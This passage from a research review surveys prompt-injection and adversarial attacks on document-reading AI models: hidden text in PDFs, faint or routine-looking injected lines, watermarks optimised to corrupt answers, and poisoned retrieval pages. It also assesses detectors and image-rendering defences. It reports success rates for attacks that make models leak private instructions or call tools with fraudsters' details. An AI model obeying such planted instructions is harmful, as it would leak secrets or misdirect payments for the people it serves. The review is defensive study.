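*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that detects hidden text. The tool searches for passages that resemble known commands to an AI model, such as requests for a positive review. It then renders the small area of the page where each passage should appear, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the passage. If the words are missing, the tool reports them as hidden. This comparison doesn't depend on how the text was hidden. OCR can read lettering too faint for people to notice, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

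PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference (a rate of 0.092%). It found no real hidden prompts in them, although the conference's organisers had reported some in accepted papers. Either the authors had removed them from the final versions or PhantomLint missed them. The tool did find the hidden commands in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, mostly CVs and research papers. But he found most of these by searching the web for known phrases, some of which the tool also uses as examples, so different wording would be a harder test.

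The tool averaged 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop. More importantly, it checks only text that resembles a command, so it would let through a false account number or a hidden list of skills without comparing either with the page.

#### CrackedPDFs

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a detector on both the structure of a file and its extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Some of the harmless files closely matched those with hidden instructions, so that the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising files that software had modified.

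On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 affected ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.960, compared with 0.390 for PromptGuard, which had only the extracted text.

A simpler detector based on word frequencies got a perfect score because it had learned to recognise markers that the researchers' software left in the affected files. The researchers removed these markers before training the main detector, but a detector can easily score well on an artificial benchmark by learning the wrong skill.

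The main detector didn't generalise reliably to new hiding methods. When its training left out one type of attack, which spells out a message through the arrangement of the text, the detector scored the affected file higher than its harmless match in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. It did well on several other unfamiliar types, but the tests included no scans, real business documents or attackers trying to avoid detection.

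#### A scanner for split-view files

Liu and Ming's scanner examines a PDF's structure without rendering it. It looks for features that could make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, characters that are never drawn and fonts without a translation table. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same computer.

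The detector found all 25 gaps in the researchers' small test files, but they had written a rule for each one, so this is little evidence of whether it would find new gaps. They also ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers to see how often ordinary files would trigger it.

| Type of finding | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced meaning | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
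| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The researchers treat these as false-alarm rates, although they did not check every file. They inspected 30 of the font findings by hand and found them all harmless. Most came from papers written with TeX, a typesetting system that often produces fonts without a translation table. A publisher that rejected every paper with such a finding would turn away about one in 15 honest authors. Reading-order findings are also common, because ordinary columns and tables can trigger them.

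Filters inside PDF software offer only partial protection. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool that advertises protection against prompt injection, blocked some kinds of hidden text but still exposed 11 of the 25 gaps. The Kimi service dropped most hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible answer, which in a payment system could be part of an account number.

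### Why most warnings may be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when few files contain hidden text. Suppose a company receives 10,000 files and 1% contain hidden text, roughly the rate in the resume study. If its detector catches 95% of those files and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will flag 95 files correctly and 198 by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
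|---|---|---|---|
| Affected files | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All files | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged files are affected, or about 32%. In general, if *r* is the share of files that are affected, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged files that are affected = *dr* ÷ (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

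Harmless files outnumber affected ones by 99 to 1, so even a small *f* produces many false alarms. If only one file in 1,000 were affected, as might be true of invoices from established suppliers, the share of flagged files that are affected would fall below 5%.

A third of the CrackedPDFs test files were affected, which made false alarms seem rare. If only 100 of 10,000 resumes were affected and the error rates stayed the same, the CrackedPDFs detector would flag about 100 affected resumes and 400 harmless ones. PhantomLint would raise only about nine false alarms among the 9,900 harmless resumes, if its false-alarm rate on academic papers held for resumes. But probably fewer than ten of the 100 affected resumes would contain a command, so PhantomLint would miss at least 90.

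A flagged file is therefore worth checking by hand before rejecting it. If the company in the example automatically rejected every flagged file, it would turn away 198 honest people to stop 95 others. Checking 293 files by hand is still far less work than checking all 10,000.

A second detector can reduce that work if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it flags 95% of the affected files it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. About 90 affected files and ten harmless ones would then be flagged by both. The resume study suggests this can work in practice. All 100 sampled resumes that both detectors had flagged contained hidden text, compared with 60% of those that only one detector had flagged and 48% of those that only the other had. But requiring both detectors to agree also misses more affected files, and in the example about ten would reach the model without a warning.

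## Does reading the page as an image stop hidden instructions?

A split-view PDF deceives a model through its extracted text, so the most direct remedy is to stop sending that text. If the software renders each page and sends only the image, an instruction stored off the page or on a switched-off layer can't reach the model. A false translation table has no effect either, because nothing uses it. Rendering therefore also covers cases that a hidden-text filter misses. But anything that leaves a mark on the page still reaches the model, however small or faint, as does an instruction printed in plain view.

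The argument also assumes that the model gets the same image as the person, but PDF programs don't draw every file identically. Liu and Ming used deliberately odd files to look for differences between programs, and 154 of their 532 groups of files gave different results in different programs. In 82 of those groups, the extracted text matched and only the drawn page differed. Nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit those 82 differences, but a firm that relies on rendering would do well to show its staff the same images it gives the model.

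### Gemini's web chat and the 120-page file

The best evidence that rendering pages as images protects against hidden instructions is the March 2026 test of Gemini 3's web chat, which exposed none of the 25 gaps until the file grew to 120 pages. The results for each family show how much protection was lost at that length.

| Length of file | Replaced meaning | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | All gaps |
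|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 pages | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

Liu and Ming suspect that the chat switches from page images to extracted text to save money. At Google's default of 560 tokens per page, a 120-page file takes 67,200 visual tokens. But text isn't always cheaper, since Anthropic estimates that the text of a PDF page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. The time needed to render the pages may therefore matter as much as the cost of the tokens.

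Users can't see the switch, and an attacker can avoid a protection that stops at a certain page count by sending a longer file.

A company can at least publish such a rule, as Anthropic does with Claude's 100-page limit. A lawyer who knows the limit can split a 120-page agreement in two so that Claude receives the stamps and signatures too. Splitting it doesn't keep out false text, because Claude also receives the extracted text of short files. Uploading the pages as image files would keep the false text out, but Claude accepts only 20 files per chat.

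### Do models obey pictures less than text?

Rendering might also help even when the model can read the instruction well. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as one to reply in French and one to reply in German, with one as text and the other as a picture of text. Each model followed either kind almost every time when it was the only instruction. When both were present, the models followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it 2 times as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 followed it 300 times as often.

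The researchers think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with text, and use images mostly as things to describe. Their defence, Pictionary, exploits this difference by turning all untrusted text, such as an email or web search results, into an image of black text on a white background before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text.

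Pictionary makes an image from text rather than from a PDF page. If a company extracted the text of a split-view PDF and then applied Pictionary, the hidden words would appear in the image in clear black type. To keep them out, the company would have to make the image from the page itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of tasks. In the first, a user asked for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, but the document contained an instruction to do something else, such as transfer money or delete a file. When the models received the document as text, seven fixed attack texts had some success against nine of the ten models. When they received the same documents as images, the attacks never worked against any of the five Claude and GPT models, but still worked 64.3% of the time against Grok 4.3 and 55.4% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

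The second set, AgentDojo, gives a model tools in a simulated bank, office, travel agency or messaging service, and hides the attack in the data the tools return. The table gives attack success rates for six models. An attack counts as successful if any of the available attack texts works. The adaptive attacks combine all those found by two automated attackers and a team of people, including attacks designed for images, and cover only the banking tasks.

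| Model | Fixed attacks, as text | Fixed attacks, as image | Adaptive attacks, as text | Adaptive attacks, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

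Against adaptive attacks, rendering the page as an image made a large difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also did little for the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which already resisted most attacks in text. Most of the attacks that succeeded against them in text also worked as images. Their percentages fit a total of 42 cases, although the paper gives 45, so each model's improvement amounts to a single case.

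The human team of seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four of the models. They could see each model's response and tool use, and adjust their next attempt. Of their 2,894 attacks, 386 worked against at least one model, either as text or as an image. For these attacks alone, rendering the text as an image cut the success rate from 97.6% to 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 47.6% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4 mini. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the same as in the table, so every model the team attacked still followed at least one instruction in an image.

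The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from tests in which the researchers had instructed it to act without asking for clarification. Under its default prompt, none of the reported attacks succeeded, often because the model held back from taking a financial action whose details were unclear.

Misreading could also make rendering look safer than it is. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the model gets every detail of the attacker's request right, so an attack fails if the model miscopies the fraudster's account number. If attempts with wrong details also count, the success rate of fixed attacks on images rises from 7.7% to 12.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 41.5% to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same change adds about three percentage points for text, so misreading explains only a little of the protection.

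A bigger worry is that the protection may fade. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, with no attacks among them. The success rate of attacks in images then rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Companies now train models to operate computers by looking at the screen, which may unintentionally have the same effect. A bank that adopts rendering would need to retest the protection with each new model.

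### Small, faint and tilted instructions

Pictionary offers no protection when the document is already an image, such as a scan, a photograph or a screenshot, because the defence works by putting the text into an image and the attacker's words are already in one. How well the attack works then depends partly on whether the model can read those words.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a Cisco study, tested four models with 1,000 harmful requests, each drawn in black on a white square 1,024 pixels wide. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions in the image and recorded how often they complied. Because the user's own prompt endorses the image, this isn't indirect prompt injection. The results show how appearance affects compliance, but not how often an instruction in an invoice would work.

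| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 10-pixel type | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20-pixel type | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| 20-pixel type, half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| 20-pixel type, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
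| 20-pixel type, tilted 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| 20-pixel type, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because when the researchers ran the plain 20-pixel test twice, Qwen3-VL-4B complied 43.4% of the time in one run and 48.2% in the other.

Compliance with hidden instructions rose steeply as type size increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. On an A4 page scaled to 1,024 pixels high, 8 to 10 pixels is roughly 7- to 8-point type, the size of a footnote. People can read type that small, but someone checking the amount on an invoice may well not read it. Sharper page images should lower the size at which compliance rises, since a setting that helps a model read the small print in a contract also helps it read a small instruction.

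Putting a request in an image can reduce compliance even when the text is legible. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the requests as text but at most about 8% as images, even in large, clear type. For Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, however, legible images worked almost as well as text. *Render Before Reading* also found wide differences between models.

Blurring every page isn't a practical defence, because a blur strong enough to stop most of these attacks would also make an invoice hard to read. In Cisco's own account of the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues instead propose a screening test that takes little compute. It uses a separate model to measure how closely an image matches a piece of text, and the models they tested complied more often when the match was closer. But the researchers already knew what each image said. A defender would have to compare each page with known attacks,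 which an attacker could reword. An attacker may also be able to make blurred or tiny text legible to a model without making it clearer to a person, as Cisco did in a later experiment by making small, calculated changes to the pixels.

### One visible line on an ordinary document

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Repeat-After-Me*, adding a single line of text to each of 100 document images. The user asked ordinary questions about the document's contents and never mentioned the attacker's task. In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to reveal private information from its developer's instructions, which told it to keep that information secret. In the other, the attacker wanted the model to use a particular tool with exactly the details the attacker specified.

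| Model | Revealed the private information | Used the tool as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |

Earlier methods did much worse. When the researchers wrote the attacker's request on the image in plain language, the same three models never revealed the information, and their tool rates were 0%, 9% and 18%. The new attack is designed to add something to the answer while the model still completes the user's task. Another language model rewrites the attack's wording after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts per document.

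These rates are far higher than the ones Zhang and colleagues found for the same Claude and GPT models. Chen and colleagues made more attempts and used a method designed for images. They also placed the image in the user's message, as happens when someone uploads a document, and they expect the attack to work less well on images that a tool returns. A low success rate against fixed attack texts is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

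Most people who send an invoice can't test a line 1,600 times on the customer's system. They can develop it elsewhere, but it then works less often. Lines developed on a different document and question succeeded in 30% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 56% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A person reading one of these documents could see the added line. When Chen and colleagues made the line almost the same colour as the page, it stopped working on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but still worked 77% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can therefore follow instructions that a person would probably miss, even when both are given the same image.

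Attackers can make an instruction look routine instead of making it faint. Some of the attack texts in both studies posed as processing notes or required fields, which few people would question at the foot of a form. Telling the model to treat any text in an image as data reduced tool misuse from 85% to 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% for GPT-5.5. The attack wasn't adapted to that warning, and an attacker who did adapt would probably do better.

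### What rendering costs

Zhang and colleagues found that sending tool results as images instead of text raised the price of whole tasks moderately, by 26 to 55%. The increase for a single result can be much larger, because an image of about 700 to 1,350 tokens may replace a customer record of 60 tokens. For a dense PDF page, by contrast, a service that already sends both the text and the image would use fewer tokens if it dropped the text.

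Accuracy is the harder problem. Rendering text as an image lowered the success rate on customer-service tasks by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. On software tasks, where one wrong character can ruin an edit, the rate fell by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not fall for Kimi-K2.6.

Long material also needs to be split into pages. When the researchers rendered long tool results as one tall image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate on the user's tasks fell from 83% to 20%. When they split the results into separate pages, it rose to 70%.

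The most serious errors for a bank are in numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked how well models transcribed words that contained a digit or belonged to an email or web address. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right from images, while GPT-5.5 got 97.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92.7%. Many of the mistakes were in long runs of digits, where models miscounted zeros or repeated part of the number. The pages were clean and freshly rendered, so models would probably make more mistakes on scans or phone photographs.

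Whether to use page images alone therefore depends on the task. They are the safer input for summarizing a contract from an unknown sender, provided the service uses them for the whole file. For a payment, dropping the text layer removes one way to plant a false account number but makes the model more likely to misread a real one. Rendering the page as an image also doesn't protect against a false number printed clearly on it.

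## Can a watermark or an altered image change the answer?

An instruction on a page works only if the model can read it, but a mark can change an answer without giving any instruction, because it alters the vectors that the model computes from the image. Ordinary watermarks do this by accident, and the effect varies greatly between models. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the model's output can make a similar-looking watermark that causes a model to fail on most questions, although people can still read the page.

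### Ordinary watermarks

In April 2025, Xu and colleagues tested how ordinary watermarks affected four models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about 100 images of text pages, tables and charts. The watermark was the word MARK, the symbols ### or a plain rectangle, placed in the centre, in the top-left corner or scattered over five places. The marks were half transparent but took up 10% to 80% of the image, so many were more intrusive than the faint "draft" on a typical contract.

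They measured the damage by performance drop rate, the share of a model's accuracy that the watermark removes:

performance drop rate = (accuracy on clean pages − accuracy on watermarked pages) ÷ accuracy on clean pages

If a model gets 80% of questions right on clean pages and 60% on watermarked ones, the rate is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. A fall from 40% to 30% also gives 25%, although it adds only half as many wrong answers. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean pages, so readers can't convert their rates into numbers of wrong answers.

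The table gives the performance drop rates for scattered watermarks.

| Model | Text pages | Charts, one correct answer | Charts, several correct answers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-DocOwl2 | 14% | 11% | 24% | 28% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28% | 2% | 36% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 6% | 7% | 0% |

The 36% for InternVL2.5 is the highest rate in the main results. Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing on text pages and tables, regardless of the watermark's position or content, and lost at most 8% on charts.

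Xu and colleagues conclude that scattered watermarks do more harm than a single one. This was true in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and document type, or 11 if a tie counts. On text pages, however, a central watermark was slightly worse on average (13% against 12%). The four sets of questions average only 25 images each, so a few difficult pages could change the ranking. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because an appendix on colour reports drops of 55 to 64% for mPLUG-DocOwl2 on charts with several correct answers, well above the 36% in the main results.

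The researchers also argue that a watermark's content matters more than what it covers. Averaged over all models and document types, MARK caused a 14% drop, ### a 13% drop and the rectangle a 9% drop. But ### means nothing and did almost as much harm as a real word, so the presence of extra characters may matter more than their meaning.

The researchers looked for the cause inside only one of the four models, mPLUG-DocOwl2. Scattered marks changed the model's attention across the whole page, while a single mark changed it mainly in one area. They also compared the vectors for watermarked and clean pages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.46 with MARK on the page and 0.86 with the rectangle. This fits the average results, but on text pages the rectangle hurt mPLUG-DocOwl2 more than MARK did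 (16% against 6%), so covering up words evidently still matters.

### A watermark optimised to confuse

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents WASP, an attack that uses cosine similarity as its target. WASP starts with an ordinary watermark, such as the word "confidential" repeated across the page. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters, here those of the vision encoder and the connector.

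The attacker's software runs the clean page and the watermarked page through the encoder and connector, then compares the two vectors for each visual token. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect their similarity, adjusts the pixels to lower it, and repeats the process many times. It can change only the pixels inside the watermark's letters. For each token, the quantity it tries to reduce is

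max(0, cosine similarity between the clean vector and the attacked vector)

so it gains nothing by pushing a token further once the similarity has reached zero. An average over the whole page could hide a small area that had survived, perhaps the one with the answer in it. WASP therefore gives more weight to the areas that still resemble the clean page.

The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask, because the attack damages the model's representation of the whole page. But the attacker can't control which wrong answer the model gives.

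Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,285 pages with 5,349 questions from DocVQA, a standard test of document reading. They counted an attack as successful if the model had answered correctly from the clean page but gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or none, from the attacked page. They used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to grade the answers. For comparison, they also tested the plain watermark and a watermark with random noise of about the same strength inside the same letters.

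| Watermark on the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| With random noise | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| Optimised with WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% |

WASP works because it calculates its pixel changes for the particular model. The three kinds of watermark occupied exactly the same parts of the page, so covering more text can't explain its success. Random noise changed the pixels about as much and had almost no effect, so the amount of change doesn't explain it either. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure, 26,761, was still readable on the page.

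Of the two models, Qwen2.5-VL was more robust to ordinary watermarks, as in the 2025 study, but less robust to optimised ones. A bank can test how a model handles noise by using stamped and watermarked pages, but it can't infer from the results how the model would handle an attack.

Keeping the watermark away from the text didn't protect Qwen2.5-VL. On a sample of 200 pages, the researchers placed almost all of the watermark in blank areas, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. For InternVL2.5 the rate was 22%, compared with 64% when they placed the watermark over text where possible. They suggest that distant parts of a page influence one another inside Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, so a change in the margin can alter the vectors that represent a table. InternVL2.5 encodes the page in separate tiles, along with a small copy of the whole page, which may limit how far the damage spreads.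 The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Fifteen volunteers then judged whether they could read everything on a page. They said yes for 99.2% of clean pages, 98.4% of pages with an ordinary watermark, 97.9% of pages altered to attack Qwen2.5-VL, and 97.6% of pages altered to attack InternVL2.5. They didn't have to copy out any text, and the researchers didn't ask whether the watermark looked odd. A clerk could therefore read such an invoice easily, but might notice something strange about the lettering.

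### How a parser loses the whole page

Document parsers can fail more completely, because an early mistake affects every later step. Like many parsers, MinerU2.5, an open model released in 2025, analyses a page's layout before it reads each block. Han and colleagues optimised watermarks to disrupt the layout stage and ran the full parser on 1,651 pages. The edit distance for text, as a share of text length, was 0.06 with ordinary watermarks and 0.84 with optimised ones. The score for tables, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.17.

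To find out where the errors came from, the researchers ran a test on 200 pages. They gave the reading stage the attacked image with the layout from the clean page, and then the clean image with the layout from the attacked page.

| Layout taken from | Text read from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.85 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.07 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.84 |

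MinerU2.5 could read the attacked text almost normally with the correct layout, but failed even on clean text with the wrong one. On 37 of the 200 attacked pages, it found no blocks, so there was nothing to read. An empty result is easy to notice, unlike a partial one that omits the page's only table of liabilities.

Taking the layout from a different program might therefore help. But WASP attacked only the layout stage, so the experiment doesn't show that the reading stage would withstand a direct attack.

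### Choosing the wrong answer

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could make a model give a specific wrong answer, which is usually more useful to a fraudster than a random one. The test used 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each. The attack requires white-box access to the whole model and the exact question the user will ask. It adjusts the image to make the attacker's answer more likely, one token at a time.

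Researchers tested Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million), two small models that read pages without OCR. When they could make slight changes anywhere on the page, they made Pix2Struct give their chosen answer to one question almost every time, and Donut just under 80% of the time. When they could change only a small square in the bottom-right corner, which could pass for a stamp or a logo, the rate was still almost 100% for Pix2Struct but below 20% for Donut. The answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same, so someone who checked the date and the supplier's name might find nothing wrong.

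Controlling several answers at once was harder. The success rate for Pix2Struct fell with each added question, and the rate for Donut was close to zero with only two questions. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output exactly matched every chosen answer.

The researchers also tried to make the models fail in any way, which they call "Denial of Answer", and counted any answer that didn't exactly match the correct one as a success. The attack often worked for one question but less often for several together. It didn't carry over to questions the attacker had not prepared for, so it was much narrower than WASP. Both models already made many mistakes on clean invoices, so the attack may not have caused all of these failures.

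The chosen answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". Pintore and colleagues say that the method extends to any text, including amounts of money, but they did not measure this. An account number may be harder, because every character has to be right. Both models are old, and the largest open models now in use have thousands of times as many parameters. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the question. This can be realistic, since an accounts system often uses the same question for every invoice, but an attacker outside the company would still have to learn its wording.

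### Do attacks carry over to other models?

Most companies don't publish their models' parameters. An attacker can still optimise an image on a model whose parameters he has and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. This is a black-box attack because he needs no access to the target's parameters.

Han and colleagues tried this with WASP on 200 pages, reusing the images unchanged. The table compares the success rates with those of an ordinary watermark on the same target.

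| Optimised for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Optimised watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral version) | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna version) | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Smaller InternVL, 2B | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Smaller Qwen, 3B | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |

Attacks transferred well between some related models but poorly between different families. If a company adapts a public model to its own documents and leaves the vision encoder unchanged, an attacker may be able to use the public version to prepare an image that changes the adapted model's answer, although the researchers didn't test adapted models.

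Attacks on ordinary pictures transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues altered images so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They optimised the images on three public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. An earlier method using the same three encoders succeeded between 29% and 43% of the time. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack and sometimes made it more effective.

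Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to using several of CLIP's later layers instead of only the last one. Different models seem to represent the general content of a picture in similar ways, so if CLIP represents an image as a market, Claude may too. But changing one digit on an invoice leaves its general content almost the same, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can make Claude misread an amount in a document. It is still a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe.

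An attacker could also experiment on the target model directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who can submit images to a document-reading model and see only the text it returns. Its review of earlier research found no previous attack on a generative OCR model under those conditions.

### One poisoned page in a collection

An attacker may be able to target a visual document retrieval system without anyone opening his document. In a poisoning attack, he adds a page to the collection for the search to retrieve. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, showed that altered pixels could manipulate the search step. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, studied whether a single page could also control the answer.

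For the attack to work, the search software must retrieve the poisoned page, and the VLM must then give the attacker's answer. The software turns the question and every page into vectors and picks the pages most similar to the question, so the poisoned page must be more similar to it than the genuine pages are. An attacker with white-box access to both the search model and the VLM can optimise the image for the two aims together.

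Shereen and colleagues used a collection of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and three search models: ColPali and GME, which are designed for documents, and CLIP, which is not. They tried to corrupt the answer to one chosen question and, separately, the answers to all questions. As a black-box alternative, they asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a suitable page. The table shows how often the search ranked the poisoned page first.

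| Attack | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, white-box | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| One question, page drawn by Gemini | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| One question, page drawn by GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All questions, white-box | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions, page drawn by either model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates for one question come from five attempts per combination of models, so 20% means one success. The ranges show how results varied across the three small VLMs that wrote the answers. None of the pages aimed at one question came up for unrelated questions, which would make such an attack hard to discover by chance.

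For the attack to work, the search must find the poisoned page and the VLM must then give the attacker's answer. To test the second step, the researchers forced each VLM to use the poisoned page and scored how similar its answer was to the attacker's, with 1 meaning identical wording. Attacks that had failed completely still scored about 0.46, because a true and a false answer to the same question share many words. White-box pages averaged between 0.55 and 1.00. Pages drawn by Gemini scored between 0.40 and 0.55, so they hardly changed the answers. Pages drawn by GPT-5 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9, but the search found them less often.

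The paper's conclusion says that black-box attacks succeed against chosen questions, but its results section calls them ineffective. The attacks seem to have partly succeeded. The successes came from visible text on the page, which both the search model and the VLM could read. The text didn't depend on a model's parameters, so the same page could work on several systems. Images with hidden changes optimised on other models were never among the first five results.

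Readable text can't do the same for all questions, because a page about one topic doesn't match a question about another. Even with white-box access, the attack on all questions put a page first only with CLIP. CLIP tends to place text and images in separate regions of its vector space, so an attacker can move a single image towards the text region until it is closer to every question than any genuine page. ColPali and GME mix text and images much more, so moving an image towards one question usually moves it away from others.

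ColPali's scoring also helps. It compares each part of the question with the best-matching part of the page, so a genuine page with the right passage scores well even if the rest is irrelevant. When the researchers used the average match instead, the poisoned page came first for 25% of questions.

Black-box attacks can work better when they put false evidence in the picture. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited small details in photographs, such as an animal's features, and added each edited photograph to a collection of up to 30,000 images. In tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the largest collections, 40% to 65% of the edited photographs were retrieved by the search and led the model to give the attacker's answer. These rates exclude about a quarter of the attempted edits, which had failed an earlier check. The attack works because the models recognize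 the edited detail correctly. The study did not test document pages, where a similar attack might change the height of a bar in a chart.

### Who could do this, and would the image survive?

Anyone can get white-box access to Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 or MinerU2.5 by downloading them. If a firm runs an open model on its own computers to protect its clients' privacy, an attacker may be able to download the exact parameters he needs. He would still have to find out which model the firm uses. An employee might know, and Shereen and colleagues cite research on identifying models from their output.

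The computing time wouldn't deter many attackers. WASP averaged about 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5. The attacker has to repeat the work for each page, which is a nuisance for a 120-page contract but not for an invoice.

A bigger obstacle is that software often resizes an image before the model receives it. Han and colleagues tested the effect of resizing on 96 pages by limiting the length of the longer side. They also prepared a version of the attack meant to work at several sizes.

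| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL, standard attack | Qwen2.5-VL, several sizes | InternVL2.5, standard attack | InternVL2.5, several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 98% | 86% | 72% | 69% |
| 1,920 pixels | 25% | 41% | 67% | 68% |
| 1,600 pixels | 20% | 23% | 63% | 66% |
| 1,280 pixels | 17% | 33% | 49% | 64% |

Resizing the images greatly weakened the attack on Qwen2.5-VL but had much less effect on InternVL2.5. Even at its weakest, the attack caused more errors than ordinary watermarks, which caused errors in 6 to 11% of cases at the reduced sizes. Shrinking images also makes fine print harder to read, which limits how small a company can make them.

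Pintore and colleagues saved their altered invoices as image files and loaded them into unmodified copies of the models, so their attack survives being saved and reloaded. But they had reproduced each model's resizing in advance. An attacker who sends a PDF to a commercial service may not know the resolution at which the service renders the page.

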